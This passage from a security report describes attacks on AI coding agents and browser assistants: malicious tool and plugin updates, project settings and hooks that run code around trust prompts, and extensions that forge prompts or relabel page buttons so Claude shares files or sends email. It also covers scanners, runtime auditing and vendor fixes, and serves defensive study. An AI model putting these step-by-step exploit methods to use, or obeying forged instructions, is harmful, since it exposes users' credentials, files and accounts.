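The paper's claim that malicious code beats malicious instructions by 85.1 points comes from the same average, whereas the difference in the main test is 79.8 points. The 95.9% also reflects a stricter standard for the user's task, which requires the model to call the right tool the right number of times with the right input.

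### Catching a malicious update

Refusing all updates would block malicious ones but also security fixes. The researchers tested three ways to check an update before accepting it.

The simplest was to measure how much the file had changed. A similarity fingerprint turns each file into a short code, so that similar files get similar codes. The distance d between the old and new codes is then a rough measure of the change. With a chosen threshold t, the rule is

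allow the update if d < t, and block it if d ≥ t.

The three malicious updates, one for each objective, had distances of 145, 156 and 233. The 40 legitimate updates, half of them small edits and half new features, had distances from 1 to 221, and every new feature scored at least 173. A threshold of 145 blocks all three attacks, but also 22 of the 40 legitimate updates (55%), including all 20 new features. A threshold of 233 lets through all 40 legitimate updates and two of the attacks.

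That 55% depends heavily on the example. The original file was only 808 bytes, so any new feature changed much of it. The same threshold would have blocked only one of 18 past changes the researchers examined in real MCP servers from Amazon Web Services and GitHub. But the method can still miss attacks in larger files, because a malicious change is also small relative to the file. When the researchers added hidden operations to one file from each of two real MCP servers, the distances were 9 and 3, far below any threshold they considered. The extra line in postmark-mcp would probably have looked just as minor.

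Reading the new code worked better. The researchers took the scanner that had checked code at installation in the main test and used it on updates. It rejected 98.3% of malicious updates with readable code. The rest were blocked too, because the researchers allowed only code that the scanner had clearly approved. All 100 legitimate updates with readable code passed. The scanner could therefore have stopped most or all of the malicious updates in the main test if it had also been run on updates.

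Other scanners did much worse on readable code. SkillFortify rejected all three malicious packages it received, but also all 20 legitimate ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector accepted all 23. Having a scanner check updates therefore provides little assurance by itself.

The third method was runtime auditing, which means running the tool in an isolated environment and watching for operations outside its stated purpose. In the standard cases, the auditor flagged all 30 runs of malicious updates and raised no alarm in 30 runs of the harmless version. In a separate test with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 US cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for an earlier code review. One audit takes little time and money, but the time adds up for someone who has to test every update of every tool under many conditions.

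Concealment weakens both code review and runtime auditing, so an attacker who makes that effort can do better than these figures suggest.

Kan and colleagues recommend tying approval to the exact code that was reviewed, so that any change cancels the approval until someone reviews the code again. Signing and pinning versions can help enforce this. Comparing the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace with Anthropic's original could have exposed it, because Anthropic had not published the altered version. A similar check would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because its own developer released the malicious version.

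For that reason, they also recommend limiting what a tool can do while it runs. A text cleaner doesn't need to contact a server or open other files, and a rule against both would have blocked all three objectives in the experiment. Such a rule is harder to write for postmark-mcp, which had to send email to do its job. A limit on network access would still have let its emails through, including the extra recipient added to each one.

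## How can a project folder or plugin run code without asking the model?

Opening a folder in a coding agent can be enough to run a stranger's code. Coding agents read settings from the project they open, and some of those settings specify programs for the harness to start.

### Settings that travel with the project

Developers usually get a project by cloning its repository, which downloads the project's files and their history. These files may include settings for a coding agent. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* advises teams to keep a shared settings file in the repository, so that everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. This saves new team members from setting up the agent by hand, but it also lets anyone who can change the project's files change how the agent behaves on every colleague's machine.

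A project can define its own local MCP servers and hooks, each with a command for the harness to run. Other settings can approve certain tool calls in advance or change environment variables, including the one that sets the address the AI tool sends its requests to, but they don't start anything themselves. Projects can also contain instructions for the model to read, which a later section covers as part of the context route.

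When a developer starts an agent in a new folder, events should happen in this order:

1. The developer opens the folder.
2. The harness reads the project's settings.
3. The harness shows the trust prompt, and the developer accepts or refuses.
4. If the developer accepts, the harness starts the project's MCP servers and any start-up hooks.
5. The developer types a request, and the harness sends it to the model.

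The flaws below differ mainly in whether code ran before or after the developer's answer in step 3.

### Code that ran before the answer

*Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, describes two ways to attack Claude Code users during step 2. The first used two settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, either all of them or those on a list. These settings exist to save teams time, but a project's own settings file could contain them, so a project could approve its own servers.

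The researchers defined a fake server whose start command opened the calculator, and approved it in the same project. When they ran Claude Code, the calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it, so refusing would have been too late. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-59536.

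The second attack, CVE-2026-21852, could steal a user's API key, a secret that gives access to their Anthropic account, without starting a program. A project's settings file could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt. Each one included the API key in readable form, so an attacker who put their own address in the file would receive the key. A scanner looking for malicious code would have missed the attack because it used a setting rather than code.

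The stolen key could expose a whole team's files. Anthropic lets several keys share a storage area called a workspace. Users cannot download files uploaded there by them or their colleagues. The researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy an uploaded file. They could download the copy because the restriction did not cover files that Claude had generated.

Anthropic fixed this flaw on 28 December 2025. Donenfeld and Vanunu say Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt, whereas Adversa AI says Anthropic stopped projects from setting the address. Only the second fix would protect a user who accepts the prompt.

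In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed another flaw of this kind, in which a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust prompt. Crosley, writing on a personal blog, counts two such bypasses within 37 days and attributes both to the harness reading the repository to decide whether to trust it. Anthropic accepted that these were flaws and fixed them. It has been less willing to accept reports about what happens after the user approves the trust prompt.

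### One keypress in four tools

Donenfeld and Vanunu's first report to Anthropic, in July 2025, was about hooks that ran in step 4. The trust prompt at the time mentioned executing files "with your permission". The researchers took this to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running a hook, as it did for shell commands. But when they accepted the prompt, a hook immediately opened the calculator. Anthropic made the warning clearer in August, but accepting it still allowed the hooks to run.

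According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's warning about opening a project folder became vaguer again in version 2.1. The earlier prompt explained that the project's MCP settings could execute code, and offered to open the folder with its MCP servers switched off. The new one asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder, but didn't mention MCP servers or offer to disable them.

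Adversa AI's TrustFall attack used the approval settings from CVE-2025-59536. Anthropic's fix had made the servers wait for the trust prompt, but projects could still approve their own servers. In version 2.1.129, pressing Enter once both accepted the folder and started the server. The attacker could put the whole malicious program in the server's start command, so the project didn't need a suspicious script.

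The same approach worked in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four tools, the answer already selected was yes, but as of May 2026 they differed in how much they told the user first:

| Tool | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | No | No |
| **Gemini CLI** | Yes | Yes |
| **Cursor CLI** | Yes | No |
| **Copilot CLI** | No | No |

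A list of server names helps only a user who can tell a bad server from a good one. Adversa AI notes that an attacker can name a malicious server "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code for mistakes.

Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code showed a separate red warning, with "No, exit" selected, if a project tried to turn off the approval prompts for Claude's built-in tools. It considers MCP servers more dangerous and thinks they deserve at least the same warning. The difference may be smaller than Adversa AI suggests, since Claude can also run shell commands across the user's machine without approval once those prompts are off. But a malicious MCP server can do harm without Claude choosing to.

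### Ways to run code that a reviewer might miss

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows why a developer who reads a project's hooks and MCP servers before opening it in an agent may still be at risk.

When Claude Code starts, it runs Git to check the project's state. It calls the program by name, without a full path, so the operating system searches a list of folders and runs the first program named "git" it finds. That list is an environment variable, which the project's settings can change. The researchers put one of the project's own folders at the front of the list and placed a program named git inside it. After the user accepted the trust prompt, Claude Code ran this program, which then called the real Git so that start-up continued as usual. The settings file contained no hook, MCP server or command.

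Other programs read other environment variables, and some will run code based on the values. Datadog Security Labs concludes that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete.

Since version 0.129.0, Codex has given hooks a second check. It stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews it. Administrators' own hooks are exempt. Local MCP servers did not get the same check, so Datadog Security Labs could use one to run code in Codex before the first request. An attacker can also get around the hook check if a hook's definition names a script, because the script can be changed without changing the definition.

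Attackers already persuade people to open malicious folders. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters asked developers to clone and trust a project. The editor VS Code then ran a task stored in the project. In another case, three malicious npm packages added hooks to Claude Code that ran whenever the developer reopened the affected project.

### Did Amazon Q ask first?

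Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for editors such as VS Code, read MCP server definitions from the project and started those servers. Each server inherited the developer's environment variables, which often include working credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In Wiz's test, a fake server looked up the AWS account the developer was logged in to and sent the result to an outside address. An attacker could have used the same access to do anything the developer was allowed to do in AWS.

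The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. Wiz reported it on 20 April 2026, and Amazon released a fix on 12 May. The Hacker News (2026) reports no known attacks that used it.

Amazon and Wiz disagree about whether the user first had to trust the workspace, which is the folder open in the editor. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". If so, the servers started in step 4, as in TrustFall. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* says that Amazon Q loaded them with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check", which would make the flaw more like CVE-2025-59536.

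Both accounts could be partly right. VS Code may have shown its own trust prompt for the folder, while Amazon Q showed no further prompt for the MCP servers. The Hacker News describes Wiz's finding roughly this way, as the lack of a separate consent step for the servers. But Wiz also says that no check stopped the servers from running in untrusted folders. If so, a developer who had refused VS Code's prompt would still have been at risk, and Amazon's statement is wrong.

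The published evidence doesn't settle this. Wiz's list of steps goes from opening the folder to activating Amazon Q and omits how the developer answered VS Code's prompt. *CVE-2026-12957* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the same condition as Amazon, but it uses Amazon's wording and is probably not an independent finding.

Since the fix, Amazon Q has shown the developer the command for an untrusted MCP server and let them reject it before it runs. If Amazon's account is correct, the behaviour it treated as a serious flaw was almost the same as the behaviour Anthropic defended as intended.

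### Pipelines with nobody to ask

Many teams also run coding agents automatically on a server, for example to review each proposed change to a project, with nobody there to answer a trust prompt. Anthropic states that Claude Code turns off trust verification when it runs non-interactively, with one exception for a particular way of working with Git. Step 3 is therefore skipped, and the project's MCP servers can start without anyone's approval.

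Adversa AI tested this with Anthropic's official component for running Claude Code on GitHub. The component automatically enables the project's MCP servers, so an attacker only has to add a server definition to a proposed change. In the test, run on Adversa AI's own repository, the server sent out all the environment variables within seconds, including a fake secret the researchers had planted. In a real pipeline, these variables can include the keys a company uses to sign or release its software.

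Adversa AI calls this a zero-click attack, but according to GitHub's guidance, quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a maintainer may have to approve automatic runs on changes from outside contributors. That approval protects the project only if the maintainer notices the server definition. Adversa AI recommends running Claude Code automatically only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and keeping important keys off the servers where it runs.

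### Hooks added by a plugin update

Unlike a project's hooks, a plugin's hooks may run in every project the user opens. In September 2026 Li and colleagues published HookPry, a system for testing what happens when a harmless plugin gains a malicious hook in an update. In their threat model, the attacker publishes a plugin and controls its description, version number and hooks, but can't change the harness, inject text into the model's context, exploit a bug or force anyone to install the plugin. The hook runs when its event occurs, so it doesn't need a call from the model as the updated tool code in the previous section did.

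The researchers wrote 40 test cases covering ten objectives, including stealing credentials, altering source code and weakening the harness's restrictions. They ran each case in 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model services, for 1,000 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed the complete effect.

The attack succeeded in 770 runs (77.0%) and partly succeeded in 34 more. No harness explicitly blocked a run. Success rates by harness were:

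| Harness | Confirmed success |
|---|---|
| **Hermes** | 92.5% |
| **WorkBuddy** | 90.8% |
| **OpenCode** | 90.6% |
| **OpenClaw** | 81.9% |
| **OpenHarness** | 71.7% |
| **Codex CLI** | 65.0% |
| **Claude Code** | 52.5% |

Hooks fired in only about 82% of runs, so most of the failures probably came from hooks that never started. Success rates also varied by objective, averaging 93.5% across the harnesses for attempts to weaken the harness's restrictions and 41.7% for attempts to keep a connection open for the attacker's commands. Network and file restrictions seem to have stopped many of the connection attempts.

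In some harnesses, the choice of model made little difference to the success rate. In Codex CLI, the rate was the same with every model service tested, and in Claude Code it had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. In OpenHarness, it ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Li and colleagues attribute the larger differences to hooks that fire only when the model uses a certain tool.

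These success rates apply only after the update has arrived. The researchers didn't measure how many people would install such a plugin or accept its update. The result for Codex CLI is hard to reconcile with that tool's review of changed hooks, so presumably the tests used an older version or the hooks had already been approved. Claude Code, by contrast, loaded three new hooks from an updated plugin without telling the user.

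In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead used hooks to insert the text of 50 malicious tool descriptions into Claude Code's context, so the attack worked only if the model acted on the text. This succeeded in 28 cases, compared with 46 for hooks that did the harm directly. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's part in the attack. But in 12 of the 50 cases the hook never started, so the model played no part in those failures. When the text did reach the context, the attack succeeded in 28 of 38 cases, or 74%.

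### What the scanners missed

The researchers also tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, found 19 using five rules the researchers chose. Their own scanner, which had eight rules written for hooks, found 20. Together, the three scanners found 21 and missed 19 (47.5%).

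None of the scanners raised a false alarm, but the researchers had written the harmless plugins to be low-risk. Real plugins would probably cause some false alarms, because they have hooks that read files and contact servers for good reasons. The test also left out scanners that use a language model to read code, like the one that rejected nearly all the readable malicious updates in the previous section. The 47.5% is therefore better evidence about fixed rules than about the best scanner available today.

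A simpler defence is to require fresh approval for every new or changed hook. Li and colleagues calculate that this would reduce HookPry's success rate to zero, because they assume that users would refuse the malicious hook and it would never load.

### What does trusting a folder mean?

Anthropic rejected the TrustFall report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to everything in the project's configuration. Under this rule, code is a violation only if it runs before the user answers the prompt.

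OpenAI and Google have taken similar positions. In February 2026 Mindgard, another security company, reported to all three vendors that once a user had trusted a project folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI loaded later changes to its settings without asking again. A developer could trust a harmless project in January, download a colleague's changes in June and run a malicious command just by opening the agent. The attacker might be someone who had joined the project since January, or who had stolen a colleague's account.

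All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Mindgard says that Anthropic expects users to catch bad changes through code review, and that OpenAI worried about tiring users with repeated prompts. Google described the behaviour as intended.

This position has some merit, because developers who trust a project often run its tests later, and those tests can do anything an MCP server can unless a sandbox limits them. OpenAI's worry is also reasonable, since users already accept most permission prompts, and an extra one that everyone accepts without reading would add very little protection.

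Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to treat the trust prompt as the security boundary, but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't describe. Claude Code's prompt did mention executing files "here", but a user might reasonably not expect that accepting it also let an MCP server read files elsewhere on the machine, such as saved passwords and other projects.

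Mindgard argues that users would rarely see repeated prompts because a project's hooks and MCP servers seldom change. This seems right for the settings themselves. But Mindgard also wants tools to check the scripts those settings refer to, which would close the gap in Codex's hook review. Scripts may change more often, which would trigger more prompts.

The vendors' interpretation of trust works best for someone who already planned to run the project, but badly for someone who opens an unfamiliar project to have the agent check whether it is safe. Accepting the prompt may run the code they wanted checked. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Anthropic would probably agree, but the wording of its prompt didn't make this as clear.

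### What the vendors have changed

Other tools show that asking again is practical. Cursor once tied approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could change the command and keep the approval. Cursor released a fix within 13 days of Check Point's report. VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust an MCP server when someone adds it to a workspace or changes its configuration.

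The table below gives the main changes in each product and the most recent gap that researchers reported.

| Product | What changed | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Project MCP servers wait for the trust prompt. | Projects could approve their own servers, and later changes needed no new approval. |
| **Codex** | Users review new and changed hooks. | Project MCP servers needed no second review. |
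| **Gemini CLI** | The trust prompt lists what the project contains. | Later changes to settings needed no new approval. |
| **Cursor** | Changed MCP servers need new approval. | The trust prompt in Cursor CLI didn't list the servers. |
| **Copilot CLI** | No change reported. | The trust prompt didn't mention MCP servers. |
| **Amazon Q** | It asks before starting an untrusted MCP server. | None reported since the fix. |

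Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that Codex's August release also now blocks the use of credentials in folders the user hasn't trusted. This helps only users who refuse the trust prompt.

Anthropic has continued to restrict what a project can do. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored project settings that would turn off its permission prompts. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code searches for programs such as Git on Windows, so that it skips folders listed as paths relative to the project. This should stop Datadog Security Labs' original attack, but only on Windows, and the published example used macOS folders.

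Adversa AI criticises Anthropic for fixing one setting at a time. It wants Claude Code to ignore every project setting that approves MCP servers or tool calls, and to ask about each new server separately, with refusal as the default. Companies can already get part of this through managed settings, which administrators control and projects can't override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's technology chief, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company had not often seen organisations use these settings securely.

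Even the stricter rules would not cover the environment variables that Datadog Security Labs used. Datadog recommends using a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials for unfamiliar projects, so that malicious code has little to steal if it runs.

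## How can a browser extension or web page get between the user and the model?

When someone uses a chatbot in a browser, the conversation is part of a web page that other software in the browser may be able to change. The browser keeps a live representation of the page's text, buttons and input boxes, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Google's *Content scripts* explains that an extension can run a script inside a page to read and change its DOM. A translation extension uses such a script to replace foreign words. On a chatbot's page, this access covers the box where the user types, the button that sends the message and the model's reply.

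Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. A malicious extension could copy the request and the summary, add a sentence to the request before it is sent, or start a second conversation. The browser sends the altered request or the new conversation through the user's signed-in session, so it looks to the provider's servers as if it came from the user.

This gets around several of the safeguards described earlier. An injection detector that scans tool results won't examine the text, because it arrives as the user's message. A classifier that compares the model's actions with the user's request would use the forged request for the comparison. Trained refusal may still stop a plainly harmful request, but a request to list recent emails doesn't look harmful.

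### What "no special permissions" means

LayerX, a company that sells browser security, publicised this problem in 2025 under the name Man-in-the-Prompt. It says that any extension can read and write prompts "even without any special permissions". If that is literally true, users get no warning before they install such an extension.

The claim is true only in a narrow sense. Google's *Declare permissions* confirms that a Chrome extension can declare a page script in its manifest, the file that lists what it needs, without requesting a separate permission for the site. But the manifest must still list the sites where the script will run. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, says users get the same warning whether an extension lists a site for a script or requests permission for the site. For a single site, the warning is "Read and change your data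 on" followed by the site's name, according to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*. An extension with an empty permissions list should therefore still produce a warning that it can read and change ChatGPT's pages.

LayerX also says that tools that score extensions by their permissions would rate this one as low risk, but that would be true only of a tool that ignored the list of sites.

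The warning may not protect many people. Ad blockers and password managers often need access to every site, and Chrome then shows one general warning that includes the chatbot. LayerX found that 99% of enterprise users had at least one extension and 53% had more than ten, so many have probably accepted that warning already.

As with other tools, an update can make a trusted extension malicious. If a new version needs more access than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. But according to Chromium, Chrome decides this by comparing permission warnings, so an extension that can already read every site could start copying chats in its next version without triggering a new warning.

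### Copying conversations

The simplest use of this access is to copy what the user and the model write, which is an attack by the direct route.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* is the original report on the best-known case. It describes two extensions in the Chrome Web Store, one with over 600,000 users and the other with over 300,000. Both imitated a legitimate extension, made by the company AITOPIA, that adds a sidebar for chatting with several models. The sidebar also worked in the copies.

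The copies asked users to share "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If a user agreed, the extension watched for pages with "chatgpt" or "deepseek" in the address and stored the messages it found in the DOM. Every 30 minutes it uploaded them to the attackers' server, along with the addresses of pages the user had visited. Uninstalling one extension opened a page offering the other.

OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. When it published its findings, both were still available, and the larger one still had the store's "Featured" badge, which is meant for extensions that follow recommended practices.

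The 900,000 figure is the sum of the two extensions' user counts, not the number of people whose conversations the attackers copied. Some users presumably refused to share data, never opened ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser, or installed both extensions. But refusing may not have helped for long. In its own investigation, published in March 2026, Microsoft found that updates turned collection back on for people who had declined it.

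Microsoft cites the 900,000 figure from earlier reporting, but its own security software detected activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations. This is better evidence that the campaign reached workplaces, although it doesn't show how much each one lost. OX Security says the uploads contained complete conversations, while Microsoft describes excerpts. Microsoft also says that some browsers with built-in agents downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

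Extensions have also taken emails and API keys. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 18 high-risk extensions marketed as AI tools. One offered to write email replies and sent the text of the user's emails to an outside server. In Unit 42's test, that text included a one-time login code. Another asked for the user's API keys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude, then forwarded them to its developer. Unit 42 also found extensions that replaced the browser's functions for sending requests, which let them read a prompt before the browser encrypted it.

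It can be hard to tell poor privacy practices from malware, since an email assistant has to read emails and may need to send them to a model. Google removed some of the 18 extensions and warned the owners of the others. The "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" is easier to classify because, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), it copied the user's ChatGPT page and sent it to a private channel on the chat service Discord.

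### Writing prompts in the user's name

An extension that only copies text has to wait for the user to discuss something valuable. If it can write prompts, it can ask for what it wants. LayerX demonstrated this on ChatGPT with an extension that worked as follows:

1. The attacker's server sent the extension a question.
2. The extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab and submitted the question.
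3. It copied the answer to an outside log.
4. It deleted the conversation, so that the user would not find it in their history.

How much an attacker could learn this way depends on the account, which may have saved memories or connections to other services. ChatGPT on its own has no access to a company's secrets.

LayerX's demonstration on Gemini exposed much more data. Google had added a Gemini side panel to Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications, and it could use anything the user could open, including emails, contacts, meeting summaries, and files that colleagues had shared. Because the panel was part of the page, an extension could type questions into it, even after the user had closed it. An attacker could ask for a list of all the company's customers without having to find and copy the documents that mentioned them.

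LayerX says it tested the technique on all the leading commercial chatbots but published demonstrations for only these two. It expects the worst cases to involve companies' internal chatbots, which often hold confidential material and may have few limits on what an employee can ask. That seems plausible, but LayerX illustrates it with a hypothetical scenario instead of a test.

A forged prompt can do more through a browser agent because the agent can act on websites. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In April 2026, LayerX reported a flaw in the extension that became known as ClaudeBleed. LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from the claude.ai website without checking which script on the site had sent them. Another extension could therefore run its own script on claude.ai and send Claude any prompt.

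In LayerX's tests, the forged prompts made Claude share a file from Google Drive with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email as the user. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude normally asked for confirmation before such actions, so the researchers had their script send a general approval repeatedly until the action went ahead.

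Anthropic released an update on 6 May that put an approval box in Claude's side panel, where another extension's script could not click it. LayerX found that an attacker could still bypass the box, because it did not appear when the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. If the user had not chosen that mode, the attacker could open a second side panel that behaved as though it were on.

Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from supplying their own text and limited them to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's email, latest Google document or calendar. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security could still start the tasks by faking a click on a button. The browser marks whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check this mark. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed this.

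The remaining risk depended heavily on the user's settings. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently. The result was the same with three Claude models, as one would expect, since the extension gave each what looked like a genuine request. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, and as of 14 July it had not released a fix.

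### Changing what the user or the model sees

An extension that can change a page can also deceive its reader. For example, it could alter the bank account number in a chatbot's answer after the answer arrives. The provider's records would contain the correct number, and the user would have no reason to blame the extension.

An altered web page can deceive the model in a browser agent. In the ClaudeBleed tests, Claude consistently refused to share an organisation's files with outsiders. The researchers then changed the page so that the "Share" button read "Request feedback" and removed words such as "private". When they asked Claude to click the feedback button, it shared the file. As far as Claude could tell from the page, it was following its rule, so training it to follow the rule more strictly would probably not have helped.

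In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says the attack shows why monitoring an agent's prompts is not enough. The prompt in this case was a request to click a harmless-sounding button. To catch the attack, a defender would have to check the effect of the click, for instance by having Google Drive block the sharing no matter who or what clicked.

### Assistants built into the browser

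Some browsers now have built-in assistants, like Chrome's Gemini panel. It loads the same Gemini web application that people can open in a tab, but Chrome gives the panel additional abilities, such as taking screenshots and reading local files.

Unit 42 found that an extension could insert code into the application when Chrome loaded it in the panel. The extension needed only a permission that ad blockers use to change web traffic. Once the user opened the panel, the inserted code could turn on the camera and microphone without asking, read files on the computer, and take screenshots of other sites. It could also show a fake login form in the panel, which users would have good reason to trust because the panel is part of the browser.

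An extension with the same permission is allowed to change the Gemini application in an ordinary tab. Unit 42 explains that extensions should be able to change websites but not the browser's own components, and here the Gemini web application was used as both. Unit 42 reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a browser that it advertises as protection against such attacks, but Google's fix supports the finding.

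In September 2026 a researcher showed an attack called BragJack. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says it manipulates the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the attack could read files and spy through the camera. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) reports that one method needed only the permissions people usually give an ad blocker and worked on all five products. This suggests a weakness in how vendors combine agents with extensions, more than a mistake by one vendor.

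### Attacks that need only a web page

The attacks so far require the victim to have a malicious extension. Some flaws have let an ordinary website do similar things.

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes a vulnerability in Claude's Chrome extension, which at the time accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to check that a visitor is human, made by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online and had a flaw that let other websites run code in it. If a user visited an attacker's page, the page could load the old version in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt, without the user doing anything else.

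Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the exact address claude.ai, and Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA in February. ClaudeBleed later used the same type of message from a script on claude.ai itself, because the extension still didn't check who was sending messages from that address.

A website could also take over OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can control their files and messaging accounts. Users manage it through a control page in their browser, which holds a secret token that proves they are allowed to give it orders. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes the attack:

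1. The victim visits the attacker's website, which opens OpenClaw's control page with a link that names the attacker's server as the one to connect to.
2. The control page connects automatically and sends the attacker the token.
3. The attacker's website uses the victim's browser to connect to OpenClaw on the victim's machine. OpenClaw doesn't check which website the connection comes from.
4. With the token, the attacker turns off the approval prompts and any sandbox, then runs commands on the machine.

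The third step matters because many people run OpenClaw so that only their own computer can reach it. That restriction didn't protect them, because their browser was on the same computer. The first two steps resemble the Claude Code flaw in which a project's settings could redirect the user's API key to another server.

OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox were meant to limit what the model could do. An attacker with the token could change both settings without manipulating the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* lists versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. The fix makes the control page ask the user before it connects to a new server.

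Sign-in is another weak point when a plugin connects an AI tool to an outside account, such as a file-storage service. The service normally returns a code to confirm that the user agreed to the connection. If the plugin doesn't check that the person who finishes the sign-in is the one who started it, an attacker can start a sign-in with their own account and trick the victim into finishing it. The victim's AI tool would then save files to the attacker's account, even though neither the model nor the plugin's code was malicious.

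### Could the extension have stolen the data anyway?

Google did not accept Man-in-the-Prompt as a software vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that LayerX agreed the attack didn't need an entry in the public catalogue of flaws and called it a general weakness. The objection is that someone who installs a malicious extension has already let it read and change their pages, so it could steal their emails from the screen and gains nothing by going through the chatbot.

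An assistant can search emails and files that the page never displayed. How much extra access this gives an extension depends on which sites the extension can already reach.

If the extension can reach every site, the objection is fairly strong, because the attacker could get the same data without the assistant. For example, the extension could open the user's mailbox in another tab and read it. The assistant would still save the attacker work, because it can pick out the few important documents from thousands.

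The objection is much weaker if the extension can reach only the chatbot. In ClaudeBleed, an extension with access to claude.ai alone could get into Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. A user who kept nothing private in their chats might have read Chrome's warning carefully and accepted it. The objection partly applies to the Gemini demonstration, where an extension with access to Gmail could also search documents stored elsewhere in Workspace.

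The objection doesn't apply to the flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel, which gave the extension access to the camera and the files on the computer. The user had given it permission to change web pages, which doesn't include either.

### What users, browser makers and AI providers can do

Since version 70, Chrome has let users restrict an extension to chosen sites or make it wait for a click (Google, *User controls for host permissions*). Waiting for a click makes an ad blocker much less useful, but a shopping extension doesn't need to run on a chatbot's page. Users can also keep a separate browser profile without extensions and use it only for AI tools.

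For Claude in Chrome, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* recommends turning off "Act without asking" and reviewing installed extensions. Turning off that setting would have made the July attack require the user's approval. Reviewing extensions is harder, because the ones OX Security found worked properly and one had a badge from the store.

Microsoft advises companies to keep an inventory of browser extensions and restrict which ones employees can install. LayerX thinks a list of approved extensions isn't enough and recommends software that monitors how extensions behave on chatbot pages, which is a kind of software it sells. An update can make an approved extension malicious, but a short list of approved extensions would have kept out most of those described here at little cost.

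Browser makers control the boundary between extensions and built-in assistants. They can stop extensions from changing any page that has access to the camera or local files, even if extensions can change the same page in a normal tab. They also run the extension stores, and a stricter review before awarding a "Featured" badge would make malicious copies less convincing.

AI providers can't do much to stop an extension from reading a chatbot's page once the browser has allowed it. They have more control over what a forged request can achieve. Manifold Security proposes fixing the fake clicks with a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. LayerX recommends that Claude's extension verify who sends each command, and that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. That would prevent a script from using a general "yes" to approve whatever Claude asks about next.

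Providers can also put the approval box where scripts on web pages can't reach it, as Anthropic did in Claude's side panel. The box should show what the action will actually do, such as which file Claude will share and with whom, because an attacker may have altered the page to misrepresent the action. This defense still relies on the user to notice that they never asked for the task.

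## How do poisoned tool descriptions and skills become prompt injections?

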